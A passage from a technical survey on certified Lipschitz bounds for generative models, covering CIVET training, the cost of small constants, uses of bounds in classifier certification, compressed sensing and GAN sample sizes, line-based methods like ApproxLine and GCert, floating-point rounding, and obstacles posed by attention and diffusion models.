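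The decoder's constant also covers changes made directly to the code, and it holds for all codes. The constant of 1.25 converts to about 110 in the generator norms, for a code of 10 numbers and an MNIST image. ZLip's average bound for the small MNIST VAE was 681, even though it covers only boxes of radius 0.05. The two figures are not directly comparable, however, because that VAE's code is twice as long.

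### CIVET: training against worst-case error

CIVET, the method in *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training*, instead trains the VAE to keep the worst reconstruction error small when every pixel of the input image may change by up to ε. It first uses interval arithmetic to bound the means and standard deviations the encoder could output for such images. It then picks a box of codes that contains the random code with, for example, 95% probability, whichever of these images the encoder receives. If the code has ten numbers, each must fall in its interval with about 99.5% probability, so the interval extends up to 2.8 standard deviations beyond the range of means.

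Interval arithmetic then bounds the decoder's error over the box. Training computes this bound for boxes with probabilities of 65%, 80% and 95%, and minimises a weighted sum of the three bounds.

The comparison with Lipschitz VAEs uses mean squared error, so lower values are better. "Certified" is the proved limit on the error for altered images, and this limit holds with 95% probability.

| Dataset | ε | Lipschitz VAE, unaltered | CIVET, unaltered | Lipschitz VAE, certified | CIVET, certified |
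|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.0049 | 0.0038 | 0.0253 | 0.0230 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.0064 | 0.0043 | 0.0486 | 0.0507 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0.0083 | 0.0049 | 0.0105 | 0.0055 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.0112 | 0.0062 | 0.0267 | 0.0153 |

CIVET has the lower certified error in three of the four settings. The exception is MNIST with ε = 0.3, where the Lipschitz VAE's certified error is about 4% lower. The Lipschitz VAE also did better there against one of two attacks, though CIVET reconstructed unaltered images more accurately. Neither guarantee is strong in that setting, since an all-black image would have an error of only about 0.1.

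The test conditions favour CIVET. Barrett and colleagues designed their VAE for changes of small Euclidean length, but changing every MNIST pixel by 0.3 gives a length of 8.4. The verifier that computes the certified errors also uses interval arithmetic, as CIVET's training does. CIVET is slower to train, taking 296 minutes on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, compared with 73 for the Lipschitz VAE and 45 for ordinary training. A version of CIVET with only the 95% box took 86 minutes and still had lower errors than the Lipschitz VAE.

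CIVET's guarantee, like that of Barrett and colleagues, applies to altered input images that pass through the encoder. It gives little information about a decoder that receives random codes. Within a box, it limits how far each picture can be from the original, but the picture may still change abruptly between two neighbouring codes.

### What a small constant costs

Salmona and colleagues' theorem implies that a generator with a small Lipschitz constant can't reproduce well-separated groups of images from Gaussian codes. Barrett and colleagues found that useful constants for their VAEs lie between about 5 and 10. Smaller constants made reconstructions too poor, and larger ones left the VAE about as easy to attack as an ordinary one.

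With these constants, a generator cannot exactly match two equally common Gaussian clouds with standard deviation 1 if their centres are more than 3.6 or 4.3 apart, respectively. Doubling the constant therefore allows only a little more separation. The generator can approximately match clouds that are farther apart, but it must then produce some images that fall between them.

If a generator has Lipschitz constant L, codes whose images lie on opposite sides of a gap of width Δ must be at least Δ/L apart. If each side receives an equal share of codes, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least a fraction 2Φ(Δ/(2L)) − 1 of all codes map into the gap, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The table applies this bound to clouds centred 10 apart, where only 0.6% of the target distribution lies within 2.5 of the midpoint.

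| Constant | Largest distance between clouds for an exact match | Smallest share of outputs within 2.5 of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 38% |
| 10 | 4.3 | 20% |
| 100 | 6.1 | 2% |

The limit is even stricter for the decoders of Barrett and colleagues if we count the final sigmoid. Their constants are then at most 1.25 to 2.5, and the share in the gap would be at least 68%. A generator could avoid this only by producing one group less often or dropping it.

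A VAE can partly avoid the limit when it reconstructs images, because its encoder doesn't have to place codes where a standard Gaussian would. Barrett and colleagues observed this on MNIST, where their constrained encoders spread codes far beyond the usual Gaussian region, leaving more distance between different digits. But codes drawn from the Gaussian to generate new images will then often differ from those the decoder was trained on. Giving more weight to the penalty that keeps codes close to the Gaussian reduced the spread, but it also brings back the limit in the table.

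Even reconstruction was worse with the Lipschitz VAEs in the CIVET experiments. On CIFAR-10, their error on unaltered images was two to nearly three times the ordinary VAE's 0.0041. The loss of quality in newly generated images is less clear. The problem may be smaller for real digits than the table suggests, since the 3s and 7s that Salmona and colleagues used were not strongly separated. Barrett and colleagues show sample digits from a decoder with a nominal Lipschitz constant of 10, but don't measure how many samples fall between digits.

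## What can a certified bound for a generator be used for?

A certified bound turns a limit on how far a latent code moves into a guarantee about the generated image, or about the output of a program that takes the image as input. The harm from a loose bound depends on the formula that uses it. The table compares four uses, with L denoting the generator's Euclidean Lipschitz constant.

| Use | How the result depends on L | Effect of a bound 1,000 times too high |
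|---|---|---|
| Certifying a classifier as a code moves | certified distance proportional to 1/L | the distance is 1,000 times shorter |
| Recovering an image from few measurements | number of measurements grows with ln L | about 6.9 more per latent dimension, times a fixed factor |
| Estimating a GAN's training objective | number of random codes proportional to L² | a million times as many codes |
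| Limiting the displacement of synthetic data | radius proportional to L | the radius is 1,000 times larger |

### Certifying a classifier against changes of pose or style

Moving a latent code in a suitable direction can turn a head or add a moustache. Suppose that a classifier scores its predicted class m points above every other class, and that this margin changes by at most K per unit of distance between images. If the code moves by T, the image moves by at most LT and the margin falls by at most KLT. The prediction therefore can't change as long as

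T < m/(KL).

For example, the MNIST classifier that Leino and colleagues trained has a certified bound of K = 2.3, and a Lipschitz VAE's decoder has a sigmoid-corrected constant of L = 2.5. With a margin of 2.3, the code can safely move by 0.4. Two random codes of 10 numbers are typically about 4.5 apart, so the guarantee covers roughly a tenth of that distance. If the bound on L were 1,000 times too high, the certified distance would be 0.0004.

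The product of K and L can be a loose bound for the same reason that a product of layer norms can. Bounding the generator and classifier as a single network can give a larger certified distance.

*Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, by Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues, instead uses a generator to bound K. Its method, PROLIP, propagates a box of codes through the generator to get a box of images, then uses interval arithmetic to bound the classifier's Jacobian over those images, much as Fast-Lip does. PROLIP also computes the probability that two random codes both fall in the box of codes. With enough boxes, one could prove that the classifier is stable for most pairs of similar generated images.

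In tests by Mangal and colleagues, the hyperboxes grew too quickly for this to work. For boxes extending 0.00001 from the centre in each coordinate, the MNIST classifier's bound was between 10.7 and 17.5. At radii of 0.001 and 0.1, it was 115.4 for all five centres. They explain that the image hyperbox then covers every possible input, so the bound is the classifier's global one. Because the generators took codes of 100 numbers, a box of radius 0.001 has a probability of only about 10⁻³¹⁰, even at the centre of the Gaussian. Mangal and colleagues leave open how to choose boxes for a complete proof.

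### Recovering an image from few measurements

A scanner may record fewer numbers than the image has pixels, so that many images fit the data. Bora, Jalal, Price and Dimakis (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, resolve the ambiguity by searching for the latent code whose image best matches the measurements. They proved that, for random Gaussian measurements, a sufficient number is proportional to

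k ln(Lr/δ),

where k is the code length, r is the largest Euclidean length of code in the search, and δ is a small tolerance. If the search finds a nearly optimal code, the error of the recovered image is at most six times that of the best image the generator can produce, plus terms for noise, the search and δ. The theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find such a code.

The logarithm comes from a counting argument. About (2Lr/δ)ᵏ small balls of radius δ/L are enough to cover the ball of allowed codes. Every code in a small ball generates an image within δ of the image at the centre, so the centres can represent all the codes. The number of random measurements needed to keep N images apart grows only with ln N. Overestimating L by a factor of 1,000 therefore adds k ln 1,000, or about 6.9k, to the number of measurements, before multiplying by the theorem's constant factor.

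For k = 20, L = 10, r = 5 and δ = 1, the formula gives 78 measurements. Raising L to 10,000 gives 216, still well below the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. But a larger error in L can make even this logarithmic formula useless. If the bound were 10⁴⁰ times too high, as the product of layer norms may be for ResNet50, the error would add about 9,200 measurements for a 100-number code. That is about three times the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, so measuring every pixel would take fewer measurements.

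The constant must hold for the whole ball of codes, so ZLip's published bounds for boxes of radius 0.05 are not enough. The product of layer norms does cover the whole ball, and its looseness matters less here than in the other uses. For ReLU generators, Bora and colleagues also proved a version that does not depend on L. The proof is based on counting the generator's linear pieces, and the number of measurements needed is proportional to kd ln n, where d is the number of layers and n is the largest layer width.

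### Sample sizes for training a GAN

In a GAN, the generator's training objective is an average over all random codes, which training estimates from a finite number of them. Qi (2017), in *Loss-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Networks on Lipschitz Densities*, calculates how many are enough. In this type of GAN, a loss function replaces the discriminator, and the generator learns to produce images with a low loss. The estimate is within ε of the true objective, with probability at least 1 − η, if the number of codes is at least

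C · B²K²L²/ε² · (M ln(abM/ε) + ln(1/η)).

Here B is the largest length of a code, K is the loss function's Lipschitz constant with respect to the image, and M is the number of generator parameters. The constants a and b limit how fast the loss and the image change with the networks' parameters, and C is an unspecified constant.

Two codes are at most 2B apart, so their losses differ by at most 2BKL. By Hoeffding's inequality, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of that range, so an L that is 1,000 times too high raises the number by a factor of a million.

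The million-fold increase applies to random codes, which take only computing time to generate, and not to photographs. Qi's separate theorem for real images depends on the loss function's constant K and not on the generator's constant L. The limited range of pixel values also caps the penalty. Two MNIST images are at most 28 apart in Euclidean distance, so their losses can't differ by more than 28K. For codes of length up to B = 4.5, 28K is smaller than 2BKL once L exceeds about 3.

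The theorem requires an L that holds for every generator that training could produce, so a certified bound for one trained generator isn't enough. Limiting each layer's norm during training can provide such an L. Gaussian codes also have no maximum length, so a bound B on their length exists only if they are truncated.

### Limiting the displacement of synthetic data

*diffGHOST* uses a Lipschitz constant, L, to decide how much noise to add to synthetic movement traces. It divides a VAE's four-dimensional latent space into boxes and generates traces for one box at a time. A generated trace counts as memorised if its distance to the nearest real trace is less than half its distance to the second nearest. For boxes with too many memorised traces, the method adds noise but keeps every trace within L·d/2 of their average, where d is the length of the box's diagonal.

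That radius comes from the Lipschitz guarantee for a decoder's outputs from one box. If L is much too high, the permitted noise can make the traces useless. If the radius is too small, the traces stay clustered around their average, and some memorisation may remain.

However, the final traces come from a diffusion model, not the VAE's decoder. The developers considered it impossible to compute that model's Lipschitz constant directly, although the model has only 11 million parameters, so they estimated L from Jacobians at 300 sampled combinations of input and time step. This is a local sensitivity estimate, so L·d/2 is no longer a guaranteed limit.

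They also reduced the radius by trial and error. Before they added noise, their memorisation test flagged 18 of 100 boxes on simulated data and 51 of 100 on real GPS data, and afterwards it flagged none. The noise remained effective when they cut the radius as far as 1/64 of L·d/2, and the traces were most useful at a quarter or an eighth. The evidence for privacy is therefore the memorisation test, and they leave other attacks, such as working out whether a person's data was in the training set, to future work.

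### Following a line of codes through the generator

For a question about one path through code space, a method can track that path through the network instead of using a Lipschitz constant. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) introduced ApproxLine, which does this for the straight line between two codes. An affine layer maps a line segment to another segment. A ReLU layer bends the segment only where a neuron switches on or off, so ApproxLine splits it at those points and passes the pieces to the next layer.

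The toy generator g(z) = (z, |z|) shows why this can work where a Lipschitz bound fails. As z goes from −1 to 1, the image moves in a straight line from (−1, 1) to (0, 0), then in another to (1, 1). If a classifier's score is the second pixel minus the absolute value of the first, the score is 0 for every generated image. But any convex set that contains both end images also contains their average, (0, 1), where the score is 1. A ball around the first image that contains the last one is convex, as are hyperboxes and zonotopes, so none of these sets can be used to prove that the score stays at 0. Computing the score along the two segments proves it exactly.

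Following every segment can take too much memory, because each layer may split the segments again. ApproxLine therefore replaces runs of short neighbouring segments with hyperboxes, which makes the result less exact but still guaranteed. It also records what share of the original line each piece represents. The total share of the pieces on which the classifier's answer is certain to stay the same is a lower bound on the probability that it stays the same at a random point on the line. Adding the shares of the undecided hyperboxes gives an upper bound.

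Mirman and colleagues tested ApproxLine on 64 × 64 photographs of faces, using a decoder with 74,128 neurons and a network that detects 40 attributes such as baldness. For lines between pairs of faces with matching attributes, it computed upper and lower probability bounds that differed by less than 0.002 on average, in under 30 seconds. A zonotope-based method was faster but proved nothing, and exact tracking often ran out of memory. For a line that adds a moustache, ApproxLine proved that the detector's output stays the same for 30 of the 40 attributes. For the "no beard" attribute, it proved that the output stays the same on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the line.

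*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) introduces GCert, a method designed to make each line in code space correspond to one meaningful change, such as rotation, opened eyes or foggy weather. For changes of pose or expression, GCert uses the generator's Jacobian to find perpendicular directions in code space that affect the image independently. For styles such as fog, it trains a separate generator for each one. If the generator is piecewise linear, GCert can compute the images along a line exactly and pass them to an existing verifier. A final sigmoid or tanh would prevent this, so GCert replaces it with a substitute built from two ReLU functions.

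On MNIST digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, GCert's upper and lower limits for a pixel were 0.075 apart on average, compared with 0.120 for DeepG, an earlier method. GCert took 0.16 seconds per image, and DeepG took 2.12. However, DeepG's limits cover the actual rotations, while GCert's cover the images that its generator produces. If the generator leaves out some rotated version of a digit, GCert's certificate doesn't cover it.

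GCert relies on the image changing steadily along the line between two codes. Yuan and colleagues encourage this with a training penalty that compares the image at an intermediate code with the corresponding mixture of the two end images. They checked 10,000 sampled changes of position, angle, size or slant, and all passed. A certified Lipschitz bound could also rule out abrupt pixel changes between the sampled codes.

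Line-based methods are preferable when the path and the classifier are known, especially if the path is long, but they don't cover codes even slightly off the line. If the code may move in any direction, the method must cover a whole region. It can be a Lipschitz bound or a direct bound on the property of interest, like CIVET's bound on reconstruction error. A Lipschitz bound is most useful when it isn't yet known how the generator will be used, because the same bound can be combined with any classifier whose Lipschitz constant is known.

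### Rounding errors

The proofs behind these guarantees assume exact arithmetic, but computers round after almost every operation. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that a network run in floating point is not a Lipschitz function. Rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so no finite constant bounds the ratio of output change to input change.

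For classifiers trained in the usual way, Murray found false certificates in 32-bit arithmetic for changes of between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, but none for ordinary test images at the usual distances. Someone who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added a million to every neuron in an MNIST classifier's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel and the Lipschitz constant stays the same. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large intermediate values caused large rounding errors, and 24 of the 9,549 certified test images had false certificates. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%.

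The remedy is to keep the Lipschitz constant for exact arithmetic and bound the rounding error separately. For a generator, if ĝ is the computed version of g and E limits its rounding error throughout the region, the triangle inequality gives

‖ĝ(x) − ĝ(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ + 2E.

Murray computes such an error limit layer by layer for classifiers and checks that no number becomes too large for the computer to represent. On MNIST, these safeguards lowered the share of test images both correctly classified and certified from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10, the share fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, though additional measurements in 64-bit arithmetic raised it to 27.52%.

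The theory does not yet cover most image generators, because it excludes sigmoid and tanh, whose computed values also contain rounding errors. It excludes residual connections too, and batch normalisation unless one first merges it into the neighbouring layer. Murray expects each of these to add one term to the error bound.

### Attention, normalisation and repeated denoising

Current image generators contain parts that the small VAEs and GANs with published bounds don't have. One is attention, which replaces each element of a sequence with a weighted average of all the elements. The weights depend on the elements, so attention has no finite Lipschitz constant unless the size of the elements is limited. For example, a one-dimensional version could weight each pair of elements by the exponential of its product. If the elements are 0, c and −c, the first output changes (1 + 2c²)/3 times as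 fast as the first element, and this rate grows without limit as c increases.

Layer normalisation limits the size of a layer's values, but it can greatly magnify small changes in them. It subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, with a small number, often 10⁻⁵, added to the variance to avoid division by zero. When the values are nearly equal, this can magnify a change by up to 1/√0.00001, or about 316. Multiplying that worst case over 50 such layers gives a bound of about 10¹²⁵, even if the real network never comes near it. Batch normalisation is easier to bound because it is a fixed affine map after training.

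In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants*, Newhouse and colleagues (2025) limited the Lipschitz constants of attention-based language models during training, without layer normalisation. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10 predicted 21% of text tokens correctly. When the model matched an ordinary model's 39.4%, its bound rose to 10²⁶⁴. The logarithm of such a bound would add about 600 per latent dimension in the formula for image recovery.

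The bound for a diffusion model is also computed by multiplying the constants of its denoising steps. If each step can magnify a difference by at most 1.01, then 500 steps, the number in *diffGHOST*, can magnify it by at most 145. At 1.1 per step, the limit is about 5 × 10²⁰. A useful bound therefore needs either very tight limits for each step or a way to account for how the steps interact.

Lipschitz certification already works for classifiers with billions of parameters whose design keeps the constant small, so network size alone does not prevent it. No certified bound for a current text-to-image generator seems to be known as of December 2026, but one may exist in the extensive research on attention and diffusion. For a model not designed for certification, multiplying the worst-case bounds of each layer would probably give a number too large to use.
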